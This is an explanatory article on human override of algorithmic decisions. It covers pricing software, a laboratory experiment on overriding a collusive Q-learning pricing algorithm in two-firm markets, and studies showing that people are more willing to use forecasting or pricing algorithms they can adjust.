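# Human Override of Algorithmic Decisions and Its Effect on Outcomes

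## What is an override, and how can it affect more than one decision?

An override occurs when a person replaces an algorithm's decision or recommendation with their own in a particular case. An algorithm here is a computer program that turns data, such as past sales or a defendant's record, into a price, a score or a proposal. For example, a hotel manager overrides a suggested room price of 140 euros by entering 120, and a judge overrides a risk score that supports release by detaining the defendant. An override differs from adoption, which is the choice to use an algorithm at all, and from rewriting the algorithm's rule, which affects every later case.

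The EU's AI Act treats the power to override as a safeguard. Its current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able, where appropriate, to "disregard, override or reverse the output". It matters a good deal which of these a given system calls for, because a person disregards a proposal before anything has happened but reverses a decision that has already taken effect.

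### Three ways to divide a decision

In *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023) studied nine hotels that received price recommendations from an outside revenue management company. A manager can accept a recommendation with one click, but setting a different price means opening other screens and typing it in. If the manager does nothing, the old price stays, so a recommendation can go unused without anyone rejecting it. Managers often did nothing. They changed the price of a given room for a given date about once a month, while the recommendations changed about four times as often.

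Other firms reverse the default. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) studies Zalando, an online fashion retailer where an algorithm sets the price of most products and managers may overwrite it. The algorithm's price stands unless a manager makes the effort to change it. A hotel manager has the same power to set another price, but must make an effort to let the algorithm's price through.

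Under full delegation, the algorithm decides and its user cannot intervene for a fixed period. Sellers on Amazon and similar marketplaces come close to this when they use a "repricer", software that adjusts prices by if-then rules such as "if a competitor is cheaper, go one cent lower". Providers advertise that a seller can "set it and forget it", which Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, read as implying commitment to a strategy over time. But a seller can usually log in and change the rule, so their model gives the firm some chance of revising its algorithm in each period. Full delegation is easier to find in the laboratory. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) had participants configure a pricing rule on a dashboard, then ran the rules against each other for 50 periods without allowing revisions.

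Engineers drew similar distinctions long before online retail. PetroWiki, an encyclopedia for petroleum engineers, reproduces a revised version of Sheridan and Verplank's scale of human-machine interaction. Depending on the level, a computer may act if the human approves, act unless the human disapproves, or do everything autonomously. A similar scale on the aviation safety site SKYbrary includes a level at which the human has only a limited time to veto an action. Real systems also combine levels, as with the pricing companies Garcia and colleagues mention, whose algorithms change prices automatically within an agreed range but need a person's approval outside it.

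### The usual case for overrides, and the usual worry

One reason to keep a person in the process is that a supervisor may have private information, meaning facts that the algorithm lacks. Someone who follows men's sportswear for a living may notice that a style is going out of favour before the sales data show it. The other reason is that a supervisor can catch errors, such as an absurd price caused by a bad forecast. Huelden and colleagues give both reasons, but note that managers may also be overconfident, distrust the algorithm without cause, or price more crudely than it does by choosing one discount for every country.

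Research offers support for both overriding algorithms and deferring to them. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) reviews work on why people follow a machine's advice only some of the time. Departing from the advice can help when the person is better informed, but people may also do so because they overrate human judgement. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that people are generally bad at deciding when and how to override. Green points to American judges who often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which inflated detention rates, but acknowledges that staff using a child-protection tool were able to override many of its errors. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) cites work by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people relied too much on an algorithm when their own insight was more valuable, and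 too little when it was less valuable.

The effect of overrides depends on how well people choose which cases to override, not on whether they beat the algorithm on average. Suppose an algorithm gets 90 of 100 cases right and a supervisor overrides ten of its decisions. If seven of those ten were errors, and the supervisor corrects all seven but introduces three new ones, the total rises to 94. If only three were errors, and the supervisor corrects those but introduces seven new ones, the total falls to 86. A supervisor who is less accurate than the algorithm across all 100 cases could therefore still improve results, provided they know when to step in.

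### Effects beyond the case at hand

That arithmetic includes only the cases the supervisor overrode and assumes everything else stays the same. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, observed that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". The option to override an automated system also changes what people do, sometimes even when no one uses that option.

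The option to override an algorithm changes who adopts it. Many people avoid an algorithm after learning that it makes mistakes, even when it forecasts better than they do. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey gave participants in paid forecasting tasks a choice between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. Participants chose the algorithm considerably more often when they could modify its forecasts, and performed better as a result. An override option could therefore improve accuracy even if every modification made the forecast a little worse, because without the option some people would have relied on their own forecasts.

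Competitors also respond. Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms?* gives an example with two online shops and a competitive price of 15 dollars. One shop programs a rule that instantly sets its price 3 dollars below the other's. If the slower shop charges 15 dollars, the rule sets the faster shop's price at 12, so the slower shop gains little by cutting its price. It does better to raise its price to, for example, 20 dollars, and the faster shop then charges 17. Both prices end up above 15 dollars, even though one shop always undercuts the other.

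The example works only as long as the slower shop believes that the rule will stand. Brown and MacKay describe commitment to an algorithm as a way for a firm to "tie its hands". A manager who reviews each price and may change it removes that commitment, so the slower shop must guess what the manager will do. Human pricing can also disrupt high prices that algorithms sustain among themselves. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) shows, in a theoretical model with many sellers, that a single seller who goes back to pricing by hand can lower the market price substantially, though not necessarily to the competitive level.

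Overrides also change the data that the algorithm later receives. If the hotel manager lowers the price from 140 euros to 120 and the room sells, the sale is evidence about demand at 120. A program that records the sale at its recommended price of 140 will overestimate what guests are willing to pay. Miroshnichenko's *Human-in-the-Loop Contextual Bandits for Short-Term Rental Dynamic Pricing* (2026) discusses this problem for holiday lets and proposes recording both the recommended price and the price guests actually faced. But CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), a consultancy's summary of work by Chen, Cohen, Miao and Wang, reports that managers' prices can improve what the algorithm learns if they differ enough from its own without being too biased. The recommendations may change too. Garcia and colleagues estimate that the hotels' adviser exaggerated its recommended price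 changes because a larger change was more likely to get a busy manager to act.

### A market with two firms

The effect on competitors is the hardest of these to reason about informally, so we need a little game theory, which we can apply to one small market. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) uses this market in a laboratory experiment on overriding a pricing algorithm. Two firms sell the same product, which costs them nothing to make. In each round, 60 customers want one unit each and will pay at most 4. The firms choose whole-number prices at the same time. Everyone buys from the cheaper firm, and if the prices are equal, each firm serves 30 customers. The market price is the lower of the two.

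If both firms charge 4, each earns 30 × 4 = 120. If one drops to 3 while the other stays at 4, the cheaper firm serves all 60 customers and earns 60 × 3 = 180, and the other earns nothing. If both charge 1, each earns 30. The table gives a firm's profit in one round for each combination of prices from 1 to 4.

| Own price | Rival charges 4 | Rival charges 3 | Rival charges 2 | Rival charges 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
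| 4 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 180 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 120 | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 30 |

Undercutting means setting a price just below a rival's in order to take its customers. When both firms charge the same price *p*, each earns 30*p*. A firm that charges one less earns 60(*p* − 1), which is more than 30*p* only when *p* is above 2. So a firm that undercuts earns more at 4 and 3, the same at 2 (60 either way), and less at 1.

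A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. A single round of this market has three: both firms charge 2, both charge 1, or both charge 0. These are the competitive prices. Both charging 0 is an equilibrium because a firm that raises its price alone sells nothing and so still earns nothing. Both charging 4 is not an equilibrium, even though each firm would earn twice what it earns at 2, because either could earn 180 by cutting its price to 3.

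When firms play repeatedly, one that undercuts today may lose out later because its rival can retaliate. If both know which round is the last, neither can retaliate after it, so they undercut a price of 4 in that round. In games with only one Nash equilibrium, the same reasoning applies to each earlier round in turn, so cooperation never starts. Experimenters avoid this problem by ending the game at random. Normann and colleagues set the continuation probability, the chance that another round follows, at 95 per cent, so from any round a player can expect about 20 rounds, counting the current one. A complete run of this kind against one opponent is called a supergame.

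Suppose now that each firm charges 4 but punishes any price cut with one round at a price of 1, after which both return to 4. A firm that undercuts earns 180 now and, if the game continues, 30 in the next round, for an expected total of 180 + 0.95 × 30 = 208.5. A firm that keeps to 4 expects 120 + 0.95 × 120 = 234, so even one round of punishment makes undercutting less profitable. If the continuation probability were below two thirds, undercutting would be more profitable, because the game would too often end before the punishment.

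Firms engage in tacit collusion when they keep prices high in this way, through the expectation of retaliation and without an agreement. The price they sustain is a collusive price. Some writers use a looser definition. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) defines algorithmic collusion as learning algorithms arriving at prices above the Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game. A market price of 3 or 4 in the duopoly would meet that definition even without a threat of retaliation.

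Repetition makes high prices possible, but not necessarily likely. Both firms charging 1 in every round is still an equilibrium, and we can't tell from the theory alone whether they will charge 1 or 4. Hillenbrand and colleagues similarly find that every price in their market, from the permitted minimum of 2 to the maximum of 10, can be an equilibrium. Their game has a known last period, but the sellers' rules cannot treat that period differently from the others, so sellers cannot reason backward from it. Full delegation can therefore have some of the same effect as not knowing when the game will end.

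An override option weakens that kind of commitment. Suppose both firms in the duopoly use an algorithm with the one-round punishment, and in one round a manager overrides the price of 4 and charges 3. The manager's firm earns 180 and its competitor earns nothing. In the next round, both algorithms charge 1 and each firm earns 30. Over the two rounds, the manager's firm earns 210 and the competitor earns 30, whereas each would have earned 240 without the override. Customers pay 3 and then 1 instead of 4 twice. If the competitor had expected the override, it would have done better to charge 2 in the first round and earn 120. But if it had done so and the manager had left the price at 4, the market price would still have dropped to 2.

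## What happened to prices when people could override a pricing algorithm?

Normann and colleagues tested an override option in two-firm laboratory markets while holding everything else constant. They used a pricing algorithm that keeps the price at 4 whenever it faces a copy of itself. One group of participants could use the algorithm and override it, a second could use it but not override it, and a third had no algorithm. By the last supergame, customers paid an average of 2.22 in markets with the override option, 2.72 in markets where the algorithm could not be overridden, and 3.12 in markets with no algorithm. Prices had started out highest in the markets where the algorithm could not be overridden.

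### The experiment

The experiment had 300 participants, with 100 in each of three treatments, or versions of the experiment. They set prices in the two-firm market from the previous section and could charge any whole number from 0 to 5, though nobody would buy at 5. Each person played five supergames, the first lasting 56 rounds and the last 21.

Opponents changed from one supergame to the next but always came from the same matching group of ten people. Its members affect one another over a session. For example, someone whose first opponent undercut them may trust the second one less. The experiment's 15,300 market prices therefore came from only 30 independent groups, ten per treatment.

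In the Baseline treatment, participants set every price themselves. In Outsourcing, they decided at the start of each supergame whether to hand pricing over to the algorithm, and those who did could not intervene until the supergame ended. In Recommendation, they decided at the same point whether to use the algorithm, but adopters only saw a suggested price in each round and could enter a different one. The algorithm was free to use in both treatments. The two participants in a market chose separately, so a market could have two adopters, one (a mixed market), or none.

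Everyone first played 15 unpaid practice rounds against the algorithm, spread over three short supergames. Participants in Baseline did so without knowing that their opponent was an algorithm. The others knew, and also read that it had learned its strategy in simulations, would not change during the experiment, and aimed to maximise their profit over the whole supergame. When they chose whether to adopt it, they saw a table of average total profits from an earlier experiment:

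| | Other player uses the algorithm | Other player does not |
|---|---|---|
| **You use the algorithm** | You 2,120, other 2,120 | You 1,190, other 1,577 |
| **You do not** | You 1,577, other 1,190 | You 1,313, other 1,313 |

Supergames in the earlier experiment averaged just under 18 rounds, so 2,120 is 120 per round, the most that two firms can each earn. Adopting pays 543 more than not adopting if the other player adopts, and 123 less if the other player does not. On these figures, someone who cares only about their own average profit should adopt if they think the other player is more than about 18 per cent likely to adopt.

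Participants read on screen that the players in the earlier experiment had not chosen whether to use the algorithm, and that past profits did not guarantee future ones. The table's figure of 2,120 was a sound guide to what two adopters would earn in Outsourcing, because nobody in the earlier experiment could override the algorithm. In Recommendation, two adopters would earn that much only if both followed every recommendation.

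Participants received their profit from one randomly drawn supergame, plus 6 euros for attending. In the two algorithm treatments, they could also win a bonus by guessing accurately whether their opponent had used the algorithm. Average earnings were 18.61 euros.

### How the algorithm learned its rule

The algorithm and the figures in the profit table come from *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025). Werner used Q-learning, in which a program learns through trial and error how much profit each action brings in the long run. The program keeps a table with a row for every situation and a column for every price it can charge. Here, a situation is the pair of prices from the last round. Each firm has six possible prices, so there are 36 situations and the table has 36 × 6 = 216 entries. Each entry is an estimate of the total future profit from charging a certain price in a certain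 situation, with later rounds counting for a little less than earlier ones.

After every round, the program revises the one entry it has just used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation)

The learning rate, α, determines how far one round can move the estimate. Suppose α is 0.1, both firms charged 4 in the last round, and the program's estimate for charging 4 again is 2,000, the highest for that situation. Both firms charge 4 again, and the program's firm earns 120. The situation has not changed, so the best estimate for the next round is still 2,000. Each round counts for 95 per cent of the one before, which reduces that 2,000 to 1,900. The new estimate is therefore 0.9 × 2,000 + 0.1 × (120 + 1,900) = 2,002. If this continues, the estimate climbs towards 2,400, the discounted value of earning 120 in every round.

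A program that always picked the price with the highest estimate might never try a better one. So Q-learning programs sometimes choose at random, often at first and then less often. With the settings used for the algorithm in the experiment, random choices became less frequent so slowly that the program would still have been choosing at random 37 per cent of the time after 100 million rounds. Because no shop could do that with real customers, Werner trained the programs in simulated markets, against other programs that were learning at the same time. Each program received only the prices and its own profit, and had no instruction to collude.

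Werner simulated ten million two-firm markets, with 10,000 combinations of settings and 1,000 runs of each. A run ended once the price the algorithm would choose in every situation had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds. To pick one algorithm for use against people, Werner scored each on its estimated profit, averaged across all 36 situations, and on the share of those situations in which its price was the best possible reply to its opponent. The score favoured algorithms that could recover after a price cut over those that did well only when nothing disrupted their pricing. Werner then fixed the chosen algorithm's rule, so it still reacted to prices but no longer learned.

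| Algorithm's price last round | Rival's price last round | Algorithm's next price |
|---|---|---|
| (first round) | (first round) | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Any other combination | Any other combination | 1 |

Game theorists call this kind of rule win-stay lose-shift, because a player repeats what worked and switches after a bad result. If a rival charges 3 while the algorithm charges 4, the algorithm charges 1 in the next round. If the rival also charges 1 in that round, both can return to 4 in the round after. If the rival instead goes straight back to 4, the last prices are 1 and 4, which falls under "any other combination", so the algorithm continues the punishment by charging 1 until the rival has also charged 1.

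All of the 100 highest-scoring algorithms in Werner's two-firm simulations used exactly this rule. Across all the simulations, only about 5 per cent did, and another 29 per cent used a version of it with different prices. Participants therefore had access to an algorithm that was unusually good at colluding. Q-learning programs can also collude outside this very simple market. In *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, Schildknecht (2026) rebuilt the simulations from an influential 2020 paper by Calvano and colleagues and confirmed that the programs reach prices above the competitive level and respond to a price cut with a temporary price war.

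### Why it pays to collude with the algorithm

Against a rival who undercuts once and then charges 1, the algorithm's rule amounts to the one-round punishment from the previous section, so the same comparison applies: 120 twice for keeping to 4, or 180 and then 30 for undercutting. Let *d* be the discount factor, the weight that a firm gives to profit one round later. For a player who wants to maximise expected earnings, *d* is simply the chance that another round follows. Keeping to 4 is at least as good if

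120 + 120*d* ≥ 180 + 30*d*

which simplifies to 90*d* ≥ 60, or *d* ≥ 2/3. In the experiment *d* was 0.95.

No other plan earns more against this algorithm. A firm can earn more than 120 in a round only by charging 3 when the algorithm charges 4, which brings in an extra 60. The algorithm then charges 1 in the next round, when the firm can earn at most 30, so it loses at least 90. Going along with the punishment also pays, since the firm earns 30 by matching the price of 1 and nothing by charging more.

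The calculation assumes that the other firm will follow the rule. That was certain in Outsourcing once the other participant had adopted the algorithm, but it was never certain in Recommendation. A participant who saw a recommendation of 4 had to consider that the opponent might see the same recommendation and enter 3, leaving anyone who followed it with nothing. Normann and colleagues still predicted higher prices in both algorithm treatments than in Baseline, since participants had good reason to know that colluding with the algorithm was profitable, and those who disliked its advice could ignore it and play as in Baseline.

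### What customers paid

The table shows average market prices. The first four rows come from the first and last supergames, and the last two combine all five.

| | Baseline | Outsourcing | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supergame 1, all rounds | 2.52 | 3.16 | 2.09 |
| Supergame 5, all rounds | 3.12 | 2.72 | 2.22 |
| Supergame 1, opening round | 2.38 | 3.30 | 3.30 |
| Supergame 5, opening round | 3.08 | 3.20 | 3.24 |
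| All supergames, every round counts equally | 2.77 | 2.95 | 2.21 |
| All supergames, every supergame counts equally | 2.95 | 2.79 | 2.40 |

In the first supergame, the algorithm raised prices in Outsourcing, where users could not override it, and lowered them where users could. The increase in Outsourcing was to be expected from the algorithm's rule, because any market with two adopters had a price of exactly 4 in every round. Over the following supergames, fewer participants in Outsourcing adopted the algorithm, and some of those who set prices by hand repeatedly undercut it. By the fifth supergame, the average price in Outsourcing had fallen below the average in Baseline.

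Prices stayed low in the Recommendation treatment, where a collusive algorithm advised participants, rising only from 2.09 to 2.22. In Baseline, where participants had no algorithm, prices rose from 2.52 to 3.12. The gap between the two treatments more than doubled, mainly because Baseline participants got better at keeping prices high.

The algorithm always opens at 4, and in the first supergame the opening price in both algorithm treatments was almost a full unit higher than in Baseline. Between the first and second rounds, the market price fell by 0.5 to 1 on average in the algorithm treatments but hardly moved in Baseline. By the last supergame, all three treatments opened at nearly the same price, so almost all of the difference in what customers paid arose after the opening round.

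The algorithm's rule helps explain the drop. Suppose one firm opens at 4 and the other at 3. Two people pricing by hand might both settle on 3, or the cheaper firm might raise its price to 4. The algorithm instead sets or recommends a price of 1. A single mismatch in the opening round therefore starts a punishment phase, which ends only when both firms charge 1 in the same round. In Recommendation, users often overrode the advice during these phases, which made them last longer. Normann and colleagues also counted how often both firms charged 4 in each of the first three rounds of a supergame. This became more common from one round to the next in Baseline, especially by the fifth supergame, but stayed level in Outsourcing and declined in Recommendation.

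Customers' gains from lower prices came out of the firms' earnings. With 60 customers between two firms, each firm earns on average about 30 times the market price. In the last supergame, this was roughly 94 per round in Baseline, 82 in Outsourcing and 67 in Recommendation. Participants in Recommendation, who could follow or ignore the advice of a profit-maximising algorithm, therefore earned over a quarter less than those in Baseline, who had no algorithm.

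### How firm the results are

The paper's abstract states that prices are lower than in Baseline in both algorithm treatments. That is a fair summary for Recommendation, but it holds for Outsourcing only late in the experiment. Averaged over all five supergames, prices in Outsourcing do not differ significantly from those in Baseline, and the direction of the difference depends on how the average is weighted. Outsourcing prices are 0.18 above Baseline if every round counts equally, because the long first supergame, when they were high, supplies more than half of the rounds. They are 0.16 below if every supergame counts equally. The abstract of an earlier conference version by Normann and colleagues makes the same broad claim, but the paper's formal result is more careful and refers only to the final supergame.

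Even in supergame 5, the evidence that Outsourcing lowered prices is weaker than the evidence that Recommendation did. In the regressions, the difference between Outsourcing and Baseline is 0.40, which is significant at the 5 per cent level. But a rank test comparing the ten group averages in each treatment gives a p-value of 0.11, meaning that a difference at least this large would turn up about one time in nine if the treatments had no effect on prices. Chance could therefore still explain the Outsourcing result. It is a much less likely explanation for Recommendation, where the difference is 0.90 and the same test gives a p-value of 0.002.

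These figures come from the October 2025 version of the paper, which appears to be the latest. Hillenbrand and colleagues, who include two of the paper's authors, still cited the 2025 version in September 2026.

### What the experiment compares

Normann and colleagues randomised the treatments, and the three groups of participants did not differ significantly in age, gender, education or experience of experiments. Differences in price between treatments can therefore show how access to an algorithm on certain terms affects prices. But participants chose for themselves whether to adopt the algorithm, so markets with two adopters, one or none differed in the kinds of people they contained as well as in the number of algorithms.

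In Outsourcing markets where neither participant adopted the algorithm, both set prices by hand under the same rules as in Baseline. Yet the average price in the first supergame was 1.64, compared with 2.52 in Baseline. The 1.64 figure is rough because only four of the 50 Outsourcing markets had no adopters. People who turned the algorithm down may have been more competitive to begin with, or they may have behaved differently because they suspected that their opponent had adopted it. In either case, the difference in average price between markets with two adopters and markets with none does not measure the effect of adoption.

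The best way to measure the effect of the override option is to compare Outsourcing with Recommendation. Participants in both treatments knew about the algorithm, saw the same profit table and had the same practice, but only adopters in Recommendation could depart from the algorithm's price. The option lowered the average price by 1.07 in the first supergame and by 0.50 in the last. The first difference is significant in every test, while the second is significant in the regression but only weakly significant in the rank test (p = 0.08). Both differences include the effects of the overrides themselves and of everything else the option changed, including who adopted the algorithm and what they expected of their opponents.

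Unlike participants in the other treatments, those in Baseline heard nothing about an algorithm, saw no profit table and did not have to guess what their opponent had used. They did play the practice rounds, in which an opponent rewarded a price of 4 and punished anything lower, and this may have taught them to collude. Normann and colleagues reply that Baseline prices resemble those in similar experiments. In Werner's experiment, pairs of people set an average price of 2.14 in their first supergame and 2.84 in their third. The first-supergame average in Baseline was somewhat higher than Werner's, at 2.52, so practice may have raised prices slightly, but the two experiments also had different participants and supergame lengths.

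In Werner's experiment, the experimenter decided which firms used the algorithm, and no one could override it. Prices averaged 2.61 in markets with one person and one algorithm, which was not significantly different from the 2.48 in markets with two people. In simulated markets with two algorithms, prices averaged 3.97. So in a two-firm market with the same rule, assigning firms to the algorithm either made no significant difference to prices or raised them. Prices fell below the human level only when people could choose whether to use the algorithm and whether to obey it. This comparison is across two experiments and is not randomised, but it suggests that the low prices came from how people used the rule, not from the rule alone.

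### How far the results might travel

Most participants were probably students, since their average age was about 24 and most had no qualification beyond a school-leaving certificate. A pricing manager has more experience and more at stake, and may have to justify each override to a superior. Real firms also use pricing software for far longer than 102 rounds. Managers might eventually learn to follow profitable recommendations, though participants in the Recommendation treatment showed no significant trend toward doing so over five supergames.

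The number of firms may matter even more. In Werner's three-firm markets, algorithms playing only each other charged an average of 2.26, compared with 3.97 in two-firm markets. Markets with two people and one algorithm averaged 1.32, compared with 1.86 for three people, a weakly significant difference. When high prices are this hard to sustain, there is less collusion for an override to break up. The experiment's customers were also unusual because they bought the same quantity at any price up to 4. In most markets, a price cut also attracts new buyers, which changes both the reward for undercutting and the harm done by high prices.

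Freezing the algorithm made the experiment easier to interpret, but it also kept the algorithm from adapting to users who ignored it. Normann and colleagues argue that this probably favoured collusion, because an algorithm that had to learn during the experiment would have done worse. That seems right for an algorithm that starts untrained, but it is less obvious for one already trained on data from human users, which might have learned to recommend something other than a price of 1 after every mismatch.

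The result may also depend on which rule the algorithm followed. The paper suggests that a different collusive algorithm would not easily have avoided the problem, citing work by Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko in which people often deviated even from a harsher rule, one that never forgives. But if the problem is that punishments start too readily and last too long, a milder rule would be a better comparison. A milder algorithm could go back to 4 after one round whatever the rival had done, or match a rival's price of 3 instead of dropping to 1. It would be easier to exploit, but its users would not have to accept a price of 1 to get back to 4. Hillenbrand and colleagues found the highest average prices when they offered sellers a ready-made tit-for-tat rule, although those sellers could not override their rules once play had begun. Nobody has yet run the Recommendation treatment with a rule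 of that kind.

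## Are people more willing to use an algorithm they can override?

People are generally more willing to use an algorithm if they can change its output. In the first experiment to test this, about a third of participants chose an algorithm whose output they could not change, while about three quarters chose one whose output they could change within limits. Whether the extra users get better results depends on how they use the algorithm.

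### The forecasting experiments

The idea grew out of research on algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that most participants chose a statistical model over a human forecaster if they knew nothing about the model's performance. Participants who had watched the model make forecasts were less willing to choose it, because they lost confidence in a model faster than in a person who made the same mistake. Even a good model is sometimes wrong about uncertain events, so people who react this way will eventually reject almost any model whose results they can check.

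In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the same researchers tested a remedy. In their first study, 288 participants in a university laboratory used nine facts about each of 20 real high-school students to predict the student's percentile rank on a mathematics test. Participants learned that a statistical model using the same facts was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They could earn a bonus of up to $5 for accuracy, and most had to choose at the start whether to base it on the model's forecasts or their own.

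In one group, 32 per cent of people chose to use the model's forecasts when they could not change them. In a second group, 76 per cent chose the model when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. In a third group, 73 per cent chose it when they could replace any 10 of its 20 forecasts with their own. The second and third groups made smaller errors and earned larger bonuses than the first.

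A second study, with 816 online participants, varied how far people could move each forecast.

| Largest change allowed (percentiles) | Share who chose the model | Average change by those who chose it (percentiles) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | None |
| 2 | 68% | 1.33 |
| 5 | 71% | 2.61 |
| 10 | 71% | 5.00 |

Almost as many participants chose to use the model when they could adjust its forecasts by 2 percentiles as when they could adjust them by 10, even though a 2-percentile change can do little to correct a model that misses by 17.5. Participants seem to have cared more about having some say in the forecast than about being able to fix a bad one.

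Their changes often made the forecasts worse. In a third study, the researchers assigned 818 people to a forecasting method for the first round and let them choose one for the second. In the first round, people who could change the model's forecasts freely were significantly less accurate than people who had to use them as they were. In the second round, the average error was 24.5 percentiles for those who relied on their own judgement, 20.3 for those who changed the model's forecasts freely, 18.2 for those who used the model unaltered, and 17.9 for those who could move its forecasts by at most 10 percentiles. The difference between the last two was not significant.

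A rough calculation with these errors shows when an override option reduces the average error. If 47 per cent of people use the unaltered model and the rest rely on their own judgement, the average error is about 21.5 percentiles. If 71 per cent use the model and can change its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, the average falls to 19.8. If they can change the forecasts freely, it is 21.5, because their changes cancel the gain from having more users. If only 32 per cent would use the unaltered model, as in the first study, the average error without changes would be about 22.5, so allowing free changes would still help. The more people refuse an algorithm they cannot alter, the more their changes can worsen its forecasts before the override option stops reducing the average error.

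The participants had no private information, because the model used every fact they saw. A sales manager who knows about a coming promotion might improve a forecast by changing it a lot, and a tight limit would then do harm. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* acknowledges this and suggests repeating the work with professional forecasters.

### Distrust of algorithms or a liking for control?

The option to adjust forecasts also made people more willing to use another person's, although the name "algorithm aversion" suggests that they object to the algorithm. In a supplementary experiment, the same researchers offered some participants another person's forecasts instead of a model's. Being able to move the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who chose the person's from 21 to 41 per cent, and the share who chose the model's from 46 to 69 per cent. The increases were about the same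 size, and the model was more popular than the person with or without the option.

*Measuring Preferences for Algorithms* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2024) measured how strongly people want to keep control, which a yes-or-no choice cannot show, by using a menu of choices in which the payment for ceding control to an algorithm varied. For example, a menu might first offer the same payment for a correct answer whether the person or the algorithm decides, then progressively less if the algorithm decides. The point at which someone stops choosing the algorithm shows how much they would give up to use it, or how much extra they would need. Participants who had information about the algorithm's performance were more willing to rely on it, even when ceding control was the more expensive choice, but they still used it too little.

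In a later paper, *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf compared delegation to an AI with delegation to another person, in hiring and forecasting. People delegated too little to both, but the shortfall was smaller with the AI, so a special distrust of machines does not easily explain it. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025) also found little default aversion to algorithms in three experiments with 841 people, on financial and romantic decisions. Participants weighed the loss of control against the expected benefits.

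People may not show an aversion to algorithms when they only have to judge an algorithm's work. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) asked participants to mark answers to economic questions as correct or incorrect, and told them that either human economists or AI chatbots had written them. Participants did not systematically favour the economists. But they had no decision to hand over, so the result does not rule out a strong wish to keep control.

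People's willingness to use an algorithm also seems to depend on which part of the process they can control. *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, which repeated the test of adjustable forecasts, found that people became more willing to use an algorithm when they could adjust its output, while letting them influence its input helped much less. An override changes the output, so it gives people the kind of control that helped more.

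### When a platform takes pricing away

Outside the laboratory, people with a stake in the outcome may have practical reasons to want control. In *The Limits of Centralized Pricing in Online Marketplaces*, Filippas, Jagabathula and Sundararajan (2021) studied a platform where people rent out their vehicles. Owners had always set their own prices, but most rarely changed them and many vehicles stood idle. The platform built an algorithm to set prices for them and tested it on a random sample of 1,218 owners for about two months. Some owners lost all control over their prices. Others had a slider that let them raise or lower the algorithm's prices by up to 30 per cent. Owners in a control group kept setting their own prices.

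Owners who disliked the algorithm's prices could not simply decline them, but they could leave. About 9 per cent of the control group left during the experiment, compared with 39 per cent of those who lost all control and about 24 per cent of those with the slider. Both of the latter groups also made their vehicles available less often, by 18.9 percentage points without the slider and 12.2 with it. Their cancellations also rose, but Filippas and colleagues counted everyone who left as cancelling everything afterwards, so this measure partly counts the departures again.

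Yet among owners who stayed, the algorithm raised revenue by 53 per cent without the slider and 51 per cent with it, compared with the control group. It did this by charging less and renting the vehicles out for more hours. Rental hours rose by 135 per cent without the slider and doubled with it.

These gains are smaller once the departures are included. If 39 of every 100 owners leave and the other 61 earn 53 per cent more, their total revenue is about the same as if 9 left and the rest earned what they did before. With the slider, 76 owners remain and earn 51 per cent more, so total revenue is about a quarter higher. This calculation leaves out what owners earned before they left, and assumes that those who left would have earned as much as those who stayed. But it suggests that a platform could lose most of the benefit of better pricing by driving its suppliers away.

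Filippas and colleagues attribute the departures mainly to costs the platform could not see. A vehicle rented for more hours wears out faster, and its owner has to clean it and deal with more customers. Revenue per mile driven fell by 36 per cent for owners without the slider and 23 per cent for those with it. An owner with high costs can use a slider to charge more, but without one can only withdraw the vehicle. *Pricing Control and Regulation on Online Service Platforms* describes a related theoretical trade-off. A platform can limit competition between its suppliers but cannot observe their costs, so neither central nor individual pricing is always better.

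Some owners may also have resented losing control for its own sake. Filippas and colleagues consider this less likely because new and long-standing members reacted similarly. That is weak evidence, since a newcomer could dislike losing control as much as someone who had set prices for years. At the end of the experiment, 55 per cent of owners with the slider had it set to the algorithm's price, and 42 per cent had raised the price. We cannot tell from the experiment how many of those at the algorithm's price stayed because they liked having the option and how many found the price acceptable.

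The platform had planned to take full control but instead gave the slider to everyone in that market. Revenue then rose by an estimated 12 to 20 per cent compared with the same season a year earlier. That is well below the 51 per cent in the experiment, where cheaper vehicles could take customers from owners who still set their own prices.

### Adoption in the pricing experiment

In the two-firm laboratory markets from the previous section, the algorithm's value depends partly on whether the rival adopts it and how the rival uses it, whereas a forecaster or a vehicle owner can benefit from an algorithm whatever others do. Normann and colleagues still found that participants were much more likely to adopt the algorithm when they could override it. On average, 53 per cent adopted it in the Outsourcing treatment, where it then set every price. Adoption was 29 percentage points higher in the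 Recommendation treatment, where participants could enter a different price in any round. Adoption rates ranged from 45 to 86 per cent, depending on the treatment and the supergame.

Adoption fell significantly in both treatments as participants gained experience, by about five percentage points per supergame in Outsourcing and two in Recommendation. The fitted gap in adoption between the treatments widened from about 23 points in the first supergame to 35 in the last. Rivals who undercut the algorithm gave adopters in Outsourcing a reason to stop using it.

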